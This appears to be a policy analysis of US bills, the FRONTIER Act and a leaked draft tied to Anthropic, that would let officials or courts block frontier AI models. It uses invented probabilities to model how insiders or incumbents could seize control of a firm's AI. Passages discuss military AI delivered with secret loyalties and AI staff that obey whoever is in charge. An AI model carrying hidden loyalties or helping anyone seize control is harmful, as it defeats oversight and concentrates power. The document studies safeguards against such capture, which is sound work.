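An official who answers to the president can act within hours, and voters can hold the president responsible for the result. The FRONTIER Act gives the power to the commerce secretary, who must consult a new under secretary for AI security but doesn't need their agreement. The secretary also appoints the under secretary, so consulting them adds expertise but no independence. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes another bipartisan bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. A president could misuse the power equally easily through either secretary.

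Congress could instead create an agency whose heads the president can dismiss only for misconduct. This would help against incumbents as long as the courts accepted it, but it is uncertain whether they would. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down that kind of protection for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Federal judges are much harder to remove because they serve for life. The leaked draft uses this advantage by giving the decision to a court. Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, reports that one federal court in Washington could suspend a model for an initial 45 days. But the court could act only if the Commerce Department brought a case, so someone trying to seize power could avoid a block by capturing either the department or the court.

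Suppose, for illustration, that a seizer has a 20% chance of capturing the department and an independent 5% chance of capturing the court. Capturing either one gets the seizer past the block, so the chance of that is 24%. Someone who wants to abuse the block must capture both, which has a 1% chance. If a state attorney general can also petition the court, and also has an independent 20% chance of being captured, the seizer must capture either the court or both petitioners. The chance of getting past the block falls to 8.8%, while the chance of abuse rises only to 1.8%, because the abuser still needs the court. In this example, letting several offices petition one independent court is much safer than letting only one do so.

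The leaked draft instead bars every other federal agency from suspending a model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that it also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending one on grounds of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and probably made such court orders harder to get than they are under existing law. Cimino has promised to rewrite the section on state powers, which matters for seizure of power because the president can't dismiss state officials.

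### What evidence is enough

Under Anthropic's framework, an agency could seek a remedy only after finding one of four violations:

1. The firm has not completed and published the required reports and independent evaluations.
2. The independent evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the job properly.
4. The firm's own assessment or the evaluator's found that its models, even with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

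The framework offers three safeguards against misuse of this power, which lawmakers can adopt in any combination. "Court enforcement" would make the agency sue for a remedy instead of imposing one. "Cabined discretion" would let it act only on the four violations, not on its own assessment of the risk. "Consistent treatment" would require the same standards for models of equal capability, forbid favouring or penalising a firm for unrelated reasons, and give firms a fast route to court.

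Strict limits on discretion are a strong protection against an official with a grudge, who could use the veto only if paperwork were missing or somebody else had filed a bad report. Amodei's newer test of "unacceptable risk" is looser, though he also wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary and secretive decisions. But a strict trigger also stops an honest agency from acting on a danger that every evaluator has missed, and it gives people who want to control the veto a stronger reason to capture the evaluators.

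Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI raises a related problem with the leaked draft, which sets no standards for evaluators and lets them certify themselves. Bullock expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Suppose five evaluators would catch a dangerous model 90%, 75%, 60%, 45% and 30% of the time. A firm that knows their records and chooses freely can pick the 30% evaluator, while random assignment would catch the model 60% of the time on average. Anthropic's framework had warned of "evaluator shopping" and suggested ratings and random assignment to prevent it, so the leaked draft is weaker than the proposal it was meant to put into law.

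The FRONTIER Act requires evaluators of the largest firms to be licensed. This should keep out the worst evaluators, but the under secretary grants and revokes the licences, so a captured department could threaten an evaluator's business. Assigning licensed evaluators at random would help, especially if a court had to approve any decision to revoke a licence.

Nat Purser, of the AI auditing organisation AVERI, complains that the leaked draft could not adapt as AI changes, because the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. But giving officials more freedom to update the rules also makes it easier for them to change the requirements on a firm that is trying to comply. The FRONTIER Act limits this risk reasonably well in deciding which firms it covers. The under secretary can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, and a change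 takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. An official therefore can't suddenly change the thresholds to catch a particular firm, although raising them could let a favoured firm escape.

### What happens if the holder stays silent

If a model may go ahead unless somebody blocks it, a person trying to seize power only has to stop the agency from acting. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a similar weakness in a proposal for compulsory government testing. Developers could release their models if the testers missed a deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as the testing office's capacity. If firms released 12 models a year and the office could finish only 8 tests in time, a third of the models would go out untested. A president could raise that share without changing the law by leaving posts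 at the office empty. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, complains that the bill most dependent on such an office does little to establish one.

The opposite rule forbids release until the agency approves. An under-resourced agency then lets nothing dangerous through, but an official can hold up a product by doing nothing. Inaction is also hard to challenge in court, because the judge has no stated reasons to examine.

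A better rule would make the effect of government silence depend on what the evaluator found. The model could go ahead after a deadline if the evaluator found no serious problem, but would stay off if the evaluator reported an imminent danger, until a court ruled by a deadline of its own. Both the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act already require evaluators to report such a danger within 72 hours, so that report could start the court's deadline. Acts that concentrate control, such as giving one person unmonitored access, should stay blocked unless the government approves them.

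### How long a block lasts and who can overturn it

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, without a technical assessment. The secretary must first warn the firm and let it fix the problem, unless the danger is too imminent to wait. The order lapses after 45 days at most, and the secretary can't repeat it on the same facts. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding.

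The June directive against Anthropic had no comparable limits, so this would be an improvement. But no court can hear an ordinary challenge until there is a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but a claim that the secretary used a valid power to punish a firm for its speech might not qualify. The firm can ask for a hearing before the secretary, or someone the secretary chooses, but the answer may take 30 days. An official could thus block a model for more than a month, bargain with the firm, and let the order lapse without having to defend it before a judge. At the earlier illustrative cost of $50 million a week, a 45-day block would cost the firm about $320 million.

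The leaked draft requires the government to go to court before it can halt a model. Cimino defends this by arguing that the power is substantial and could be abused, and that courts can move quickly in emergencies, as they do over dangerous workplaces (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Mowshowitz replies that some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone, so the government has to take the model down first and argue about it later. He takes the danger of abuse seriously, especially abuse of threats, but thinks Anthropic has put its business interests first.

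Speed matters if the threat is a seizure of power. The California court took 17 days to act on the Pentagon's measures. In the earlier illustration, where a shutdown becomes less likely to work each week, a delay that long would cut the chance of success from 90% to about 34%. A judge might act much faster in a real emergency, but a law that relies on that should set a deadline in hours.

Anthropic's framework contains a compromise that the leaked draft left out. In cases of imminent catastrophe, a block could take effect at once but would expire after a set period unless a court upheld it. A period of two weeks would give the court time for a first hearing. The firm should be able to sue on the first day, and only the court should be able to extend the block.

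The two bills also set different standards for judges reviewing a block. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or "arbitrary, capricious", a test of whether the secretary's reasons were rational, not whether they were right. Under the leaked draft, the court would decide everything "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would also have to weigh the harm that a block would do to the firm, its users and the public. Calvin points out that nothing requires the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model, a gap that is easy to fix. Judges could reasonably defer to an independent evaluator's technical findings but not to an official's explanation of why one firm was blocked and another wasn't.

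### Older powers and the government's own use

A carefully limited veto protects little if officials can use a less restricted power instead. Of all the clauses in these drafts, the one that most restrains incumbents is in the FRONTIER Act. It makes the Act's procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that breaks this rule is unenforceable, and a firm can sue over it.

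It applies only if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the official's reason. An official who cited trade or supply-chain security might avoid it, unless a court questioned the stated reason. Cimino said Anthropic's draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. The June directive was based on export controls, and Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export law. A stronger clause would apply to any federal order that takes a frontier model away from the general public, whatever reason the official gives.

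The vetoes do even less about AI that the government itself uses. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the executive is usually the first to decide what is lawful. Even without that exclusion, an incumbent who holds the veto would be unlikely to use it against their own systems.

Forethought addresses this gap by proposing that government AI should not serve partisan interests, that the armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The second proposal depends on the third, because buying from more suppliers helps only if each one's share is too small for a coup. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three suppliers independently has a 10% chance of delivering systems with a secret loyalty. If a coup needs all three suppliers'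 systems, the chance that all are compromised is 0.1%. If any one supplier's systems would be enough, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27%, compared with 10% for a single supplier.

Limiting what one person can direct is harder, because the Constitution gives the US president command of the armed forces. Congress might still decide what the forces may buy, and require several officers to confirm an order before certain systems act on it. It could also give judges or its own committees access to records of how agencies use AI. A president could resist these measures, but would then have to break a clear rule in front of the officers whose cooperation it requires.

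### What the holder may never do

A veto holder who can attach conditions to an approval can use those conditions to command the firm. One way to tell a block from a command is to ask whether the firm could obey it by switching the model off and doing nothing else. A firm could obey an order to stop a training run this way, but not an order to appoint a director, retrain a model or deliver a copy. The law should make orders that fail this test void.

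A ban on the government appointing a firm's directors or executives is the simplest to write and enforce, because a firm has to make such appointments in the open. The ban should also cover vetoes over appointments, since an official who can reject every candidate but one can in effect choose who is appointed.

Directing training is harder to rule out. The FRONTIER Act requires each order to describe any corrective action that would remove the danger, which is fair to the firm. But a captured secretary could describe a correction that changes whose instructions the model follows. The firm should be free to choose any remedy that removes the danger, and an independent evaluator, not the secretary, should judge whether it works.

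The veto holder should also never take the model or reserve it for selected users. The FRONTIER Act allows blocks that apply only to particular people or uses, which permits narrow halts but also shutdowns that exempt the government and its friends. A block should also bind government users, except testers checking whether the danger has passed. They should work on the firm's computers so that no copy leaves the firm.

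Trading approval for favours is the hardest abuse to prevent, because the firm may be glad to grant them. The law could cancel any promise a firm makes while a block is in force, unless the promise removes the stated danger, and require officials to publicly disclose every meeting about the block. A firm that expects another review next year might still offer favours before a block is imposed. A clear, published test that every firm can pass would most reduce what officials can demand, because they would have to approve any model that passed it.

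### Should firms write the rules?

Some critics object more to who wrote the draft than to any clause in it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. Neely credits the leaked draft with proposing a test that a court can enforce, but observes that regulated companies tend to set standards they can meet, and that definitions and burdens of proof matter more than the headline proposal.

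Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and create a power to block their models. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill* relays a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic put a bipartisan Senate agreement on hold. The company objected, among other things, to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to halt models. It also wanted firms to disclose their risks publicly, so it was not opposing every burden on itself.

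The charge that Anthropic wants to keep out small competitors is weaker. Its framework covers only developers that use more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on research. A limit on how fast the whole industry advances might help a firm that is already ahead, though Anthropic would have to slow down too. The company has already delayed training its next model from November to January.

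Hashim explains the leaked draft more sympathetically, as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. That experience gives Anthropic a selfish reason to want strong courts and weak officials, but an honest firm would also need strong courts if an incumbent tried to seize its AI. So it makes more sense to judge each clause by what a bad official and a bad chief executive could each do with it. Court review from the first day passes both tests. A clause that lets evaluators certify themselves while depending on the firm for their income fails the second. Congress can take technical advice from the firms, but people who don't work for them should write the definitions.

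### Duties to disclose, without a veto

Lawmakers could also require firms to disclose what they are doing without giving anyone a new power to stop them. An official who can't delay a product has much less to bargain with, so this option adds little to the power of incumbents. It also leaves the firm's board, trust and staff in charge of the response and gives them better information. Anthropic's framework nonetheless treats disclosure as insufficient by itself, because a firm could publish a frightening result and release the model anyway.

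Disclosure would have to cover more than test scores to make a seizure of power harder. A firm could report who has unmonitored access to its strongest models, whose instructions take priority in those models, and every request from an official for special access. Its evaluators and more than one public body should receive the full report, and the public should get a version without security details. The reporting rules need careful definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. A chief executive planning a seizure would also lie in the report, so the duty works only if evaluators or staff can check its contents.

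Disclosure would do more good at Anthropic than at Meta. Anthropic's trust could replace directors who ignored a warning, while Mark Zuckerberg could replace any Meta director who acted on a warning.

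## Compare whole arrangements with numbers

A hypothetical firm has a board, a trust and a staff, and anyone who wants to seize its AI must capture all three. The chances of capture are again 0.2 for the board, 0.3 for the trust and 0.5 for the staff. The comparison shows how the tests fit together and which inputs matter most. All its inputs are invented, so it doesn't estimate the risk at any real company.

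Insiders and incumbents need separate scores, because a veto can stop one group and help the other. Each score is the chance that an attempt by that group to seize power succeeds.

### Four arrangements for one firm

In Arrangement A, the firm has only its private checks. An insider must capture all three bodies and so must an official, so both have the same chance:

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03, or 3%.

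Arrangement B adds a government agency that can block the training or use of a model for as long as it likes, without going to court. Insiders must now capture the agency too, which has a chance of 0.2:

0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

Incumbents already hold the veto, so it doesn't stand in their way. They can also threaten to keep the firm's product off the market until they get control of the model. Suppose the threat raises the chance of capturing the board from 0.2 to 0.4, the trust from 0.3 to 0.45 and the staff from 0.5 to 0.6. The board weakens most because directors answer for the firm's survival, while trustees without shares have less to lose. The incumbents' chance is then

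0.4 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.108, or 10.8%.

In Arrangement C, the agency can block a model only by persuading a court, which is one of the options in Anthropic's framework. As before, insiders get past such a block if they capture either the agency (0.2) or the court (0.05), which happens 24% of the time. Their overall chance is

0.03 × 0.24 = 0.0072, or about 0.7%.

Officials can still threaten to sue, but a firm that expects to win in court has less reason to give in. Suppose the threat raises the three chances only to 0.22, 0.33 and 0.52. The incumbents' chance is then

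0.22 × 0.33 × 0.52 ≈ 0.038, or 3.8%.

Arrangement D is B plus a power to command, such as a clause that lets an official take over a model in an emergency. Suppose each group has a 0.05 chance of capturing that power. An attempt can now succeed by the old route or the new one:

- insiders: 1 − 0.994 × 0.95 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%;
- incumbents: 1 − 0.892 × 0.95 ≈ 0.153, or 15.3%.

So D is worse than A against both groups, even though the 0.05 figure favors D. As in the earlier example, the insiders' chance would be at least 20% if one official held both the veto and the command. An incumbent who lawfully held the command wouldn't have to capture anything.

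| Arrangement | Insiders | Incumbents | Average if each group makes half the attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: private checks only | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| B: A plus an unrestrained veto | 0.6% | 10.8% | 5.7% |
| C: A plus a veto that needs a court | 0.7% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| D: B plus a power to command | 5.6% | 15.3% | 10.4% |

### How many attempts come from insiders

Whether B or C is safer than A depends on who is likely to try. If insiders make a share *s* of the attempts, the overall risk under B is 0.006*s* + 0.108(1 − *s*). That equals A's 3% when

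*s* = (0.108 − 0.03) / (0.108 − 0.006) ≈ 0.76.

B is therefore safer than A only if more than about 76% of attempts come from insiders. The same calculation for C gives

*s* = (0.0378 − 0.03) / (0.0378 − 0.0072) ≈ 0.25,

so C is safer than A once insiders make up more than about 25% of attempts. B is safer than C only above 98%, because C does almost as well against insiders and far better against incumbents.

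Nobody knows the real share, but it may be possible to decide without it. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) describes break-even analysis as a way to weigh benefits that regulators can't put a number on. The analyst works out how large the unknown would have to be to change the decision, then asks whether that is plausible. Sunstein (2024) discusses a US rule on rear visibility in cars, which officials defended partly by citing values they could not quantify, such as sparing parents the lifelong anguish of having run over their own children.

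The historical record gives little help in judging whether B's break-even of 76% is plausible, because it contains almost no coup attempts by the heads of companies, who have never before had a product that could replace an army. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) verified 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, in which sitting leaders illegally extended their own power. *Coups and Regimes* counts 491 ordinary coup attempts since 1950. If the lists don't overlap, sitting leaders made about 23% of the attempts. The other 77% shouldn't be read as clearing B's break-even, because those attempts were mostly by soldiers and others inside the state, who are incumbents too. Two of the three groups that Forethought thinks most likely to attempt a coup, heads of state and military officials, are also incumbents, though Forethought's list gives no proportions.

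The 3% is better read as the chance of success among people who want to seize the AI and look for a way, including those who never try, than as the success rate of actual attempts. About half of the 491 attempts succeeded, but plotters probably hold back until they expect to win.

The law may also change insiders' share of attempts. Under B, an incumbent is 18 times as likely to succeed as an insider, so an ambitious person would do better to seek public office than a job at the firm. A's risk is 3% whoever tries, so the comparison depends only on the share after the law takes effect. A share of 80% would favour B if it held under the new law, but a drop to 70% would favour A.

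### The United States does not start from Arrangement A

US officials already have several ways to stop a model, and firms know it. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that the export controls on Anthropic in June turned a voluntary review into "de facto licensing". In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that the administration was regularly preventing releases without specifying its criteria. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) pointed out that the government had still not published its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

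The threat is also credible. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded in June that the government now had the power and the willingness to stop a frontier model. Six days after the directive, the White House and Anthropic were drafting a joint framework for assessing risks, according to the Miami Herald (2026). The framework may have been sensible, but it shows how soon a blocked firm starts to negotiate.

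These older powers create much of the threat from incumbents that B does, without B's protection against insiders. On the invented numbers, an attempt by insiders would have a 3% chance of succeeding and one by incumbents 10.8%, which averages 6.9% if each group made half the attempts.

Suppose Congress then passed C's veto and left the older powers in place. The insiders' chance would fall to 0.7%, but incumbents would keep using whichever power had the fewest limits, so the average would fall only to 5.8%. If C's procedure became the only way for federal officials to restrict a model, the average would be 2.2%. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from closing off the older powers, and the rest comes from the new veto.

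### Changing the inputs

The table varies one assumption at a time. Each pair of figures gives the insiders' chance first and the incumbents' second. The last two columns give the share of attempts that must come from insiders before B or C is safer than A.

| Change | A | B | C | B safer above | C safer above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% / 3.0% | 0.6% / 10.8% | 0.7% / 3.8% | 76% | 25% |
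| A 2% shared cause | 4.5% / 4.5% | 2.5% / 11.9% | 2.6% / 5.2% | 78% | 27% |
| The block waits 17 days for a court | 3.0% / 3.0% | 0.6% / 10.8% | 2.2% / 3.8% | 76% | 50% |
| The block comes first and the court weeks later | 3.0% / 3.0% | 0.6% / 10.8% | 0.7% / 6.8% | 76% | 62% |
| Staff who obey anyone in charge | 6.0% / 6.0% | 1.2% / 18.0% | 1.4% / 7.3% | 71% | 22% |
| Staff who obey insiders but may refuse officials | 6.0% / 3.0% | 1.2% / 10.8% | 1.4% / 3.8% | 62% | 15% |

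For the shared cause, suppose there is a 2% chance that one event, such as a forged safety report that everyone relies on, captures every body except the court. Each body's total chance of capture stays the same, so its separate chance falls slightly. A's risk becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.184 × 0.286 × 0.490 ≈ 0.045.

B's veto now cuts the insiders' chance by less than half, instead of by four-fifths. But the break-even shares barely change, because the shared cause adds a similar amount to the risk under every arrangement.

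Dependence between the agency and the firm does more damage. If the agency believes whatever the firm's board, trust and staff tell it, insiders who have captured those three have captured the agency too. Their chance returns to 3% under both B and C, while incumbents keep the threat, so neither can be safer than A.

If insiders make half the attempts, C stays safer than A despite dependence as long as insiders who have captured the firm's own bodies get past the block less than 74% of the time (0.03 × 0.74 + 0.038 ≈ 0.06, the sum of A's two scores). This limit is the same whether they capture the agency, act too fast for it to respond or keep it from finding out.

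The FRONTIER Act has weaknesses on this point. According to the Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), an otherwise admiring review of the bill, it gives the new under secretary for AI security no power to demand documents or compel testimony. The under secretary would also have no fixed term and no Senate confirmation. The same review reports that the Supreme Court ended removal protections for agency officials in June 2026, so Congress can no longer make an agency independent by forbidding the president to dismiss its head. In Arrangement C, the court is therefore the only part of the block that the president cannot control.

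Congress can at least write an agency into law. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks, existed only under an executive order. In January 2025, a departmental memo dissolved it while it was investigating the Salt Typhoon attack on telephone companies.

#### A slower court

C's scores are based on the court acting in time. In the earlier illustration, a 17-day wait for a court cut a shutdown's chance of working to about 34%. Insiders then get past the block 74% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.34), the level at which C loses its advantage if half the attempts come from insiders.

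Letting the block take effect before the court rules solves that problem but gives officials time to bargain. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm must wait 45 days for an ordinary court challenge. It can shorten the wait to 37 days by asking for a hearing on the first day, because the secretary must decide within 30 days and the provisional order lapses a week later. Congress gets a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the bill requires the secretary to publish only final orders. Officials could therefore pressure a firm for five weeks without the public knowing.

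Suppose this puts the threat halfway between B's and C's, with chances of 0.31 for the board, 0.39 for the trust and 0.56 for the staff. The incumbents' chance is then 6.8%, and the veto helps only if insiders make more than 62% of attempts.

ARI proposes a better sequence. An emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court decided, but would lapse if the court didn't rule within a fixed period. This stops an insider who acts quickly and makes officials defend the order within three days. ARI doesn't say how long the fixed period would be, and a long one would bring back much of the threat. The order could also require "specific mitigations", which a firm might not be able to satisfy just by switching the model off, so the government would have some power to command firms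 as well as to block them.

#### A weaker staff

As before, replacing the staff with AI that obeys whoever is in charge doubles A's risk to 6%. The break-even shares fall only slightly, but the choice of arrangement now changes the risk by more. If half the attempts come from insiders, choosing C over A lowers the risk by about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 before, while choosing B over A raises it by 3.6 points, compared with 2.7.

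The shares change more if the AI obeys the firm's leaders but not officials. Insiders then have a 6% chance under A while incumbents stay at 3%, so C is worth having even if only 15% of attempts come from insiders. The 3% may be too low, because the AI might obey only the chief executive, and officials would then need to capture just one person.

The law can also weaken human staff. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act protected whistleblowers throughout the industry, but the bill no longer includes those protections. An employee could report a danger through the bill's confidential channel and still be fired for it.

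### Which results hold up

D is worse than A in every case in the table. With staff who obey anyone, D does almost as well as A against insiders (6.1% compared with 6.0%), but it gives incumbents a 22% chance of success. An official could misuse a power to command most easily at a firm with weak private checks, which is also where that power can look most attractive.

C is safer than B unless nearly all attempts come from insiders. Even with the slow court that delays every block, which weakens this result most, B is safer only if insiders make more than 81% of attempts.

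C's advantage over A is much less secure because it depends on how much a threat from officials weakens the firm's own checks. When insiders make half the attempts, even a perfect veto can only remove the insiders' 3% chance of success, so it does harm overall if it more than doubles the incumbents' chance. Both B and C become worse than A once the threat makes each private body about a fifth easier to capture, raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.24 for the board, from 0.3 to 0.36 for the trust and from 0.5 to 0.6 for the staff. Nobody could measure changes this small today.

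The best available evidence comes from one firm, Anthropic. It refused the Pentagon's demands in February 2026, although it stood to lose a great deal, and negotiated with the Commerce Department in June. The June demands were more reasonable, so the two cases don't show how a board would respond to an official who asked for control of a model.

Lawmakers can weaken the threat without knowing the exact number. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, told Axios that tests tied to a release are likely to be rushed, and that officials should instead assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. Regular assessments would also cover models that a company never releases, and would give officials fewer chances to hold up a launch while they bargain.

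The share of attempts made by insiders, the chance of capturing a particular trustee and the chance that several bodies are captured together are just as hard to measure. Other inputs are easier to check. Court records show how fast judges act, company charters and statutes show who can dismiss whom, and drills with planted flaws can show how often an agency misses something. A sensible analyst would check those inputs, try a wide range of values for the rest and distrust any proposal that looks good only at one end of the range.

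### A checklist for a real proposal

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a paper that defends vetoes over military uses of research, suggests six protections against capture: a narrow scope, triggers fixed in advance, several decision-makers, independent appeals, published decisions and an expiry date. All six are useful for AI, but they don't deal with commands disguised as blocks or with older powers that officials could use instead. The checklist adds questions about both and applies each question to the FRONTIER Act as an example.

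| Question | Warning sign | The FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does the veto cover training and internal use? | It covers only releases | Yes |
| Do its grounds include acts that concentrate control? | They count only deaths and damage | No |
| Can the holder find a danger without the firm's help? | It relies on the firm's reports | Partly: licensed evaluators work at about five firms, but the agency has no investigators |
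| Can staff report a danger safely? | They can lose their jobs | The bill adds no protection |
| Can more than one office start a block? | One silent official can let a seizure through | No |
| Can others undo a seizure without the holder's consent? | The holder can protect the seizer | Mostly, unless they need to use a blocked model |
| Who can dismiss the holder? | The president, or the firm's founder | The president |
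| How soon can a block take effect? | After weeks in court | At once |
| How soon can a judge review it? | After the firm has had to bargain | After up to 45 days, except for some constitutional claims |
| Does the block expire? | It lasts until an official relents | Yes, but the secretary can renew a final order on new findings |
| Could the firm obey by switching the model off? | Officials can order retraining, a handover or an appointment | Mostly, though an order may describe a correction |
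| Can officials exempt themselves or their friends? | The block covers only some users | Yes |
| Do older powers to stop a model remain? | Officials can avoid the new limits | Yes, if they act on grounds other than catastrophic risk |
| What share of attempts must come from insiders for the veto to help? | Well over half | About 62% on the invented numbers, if officials can't fall back on older powers |
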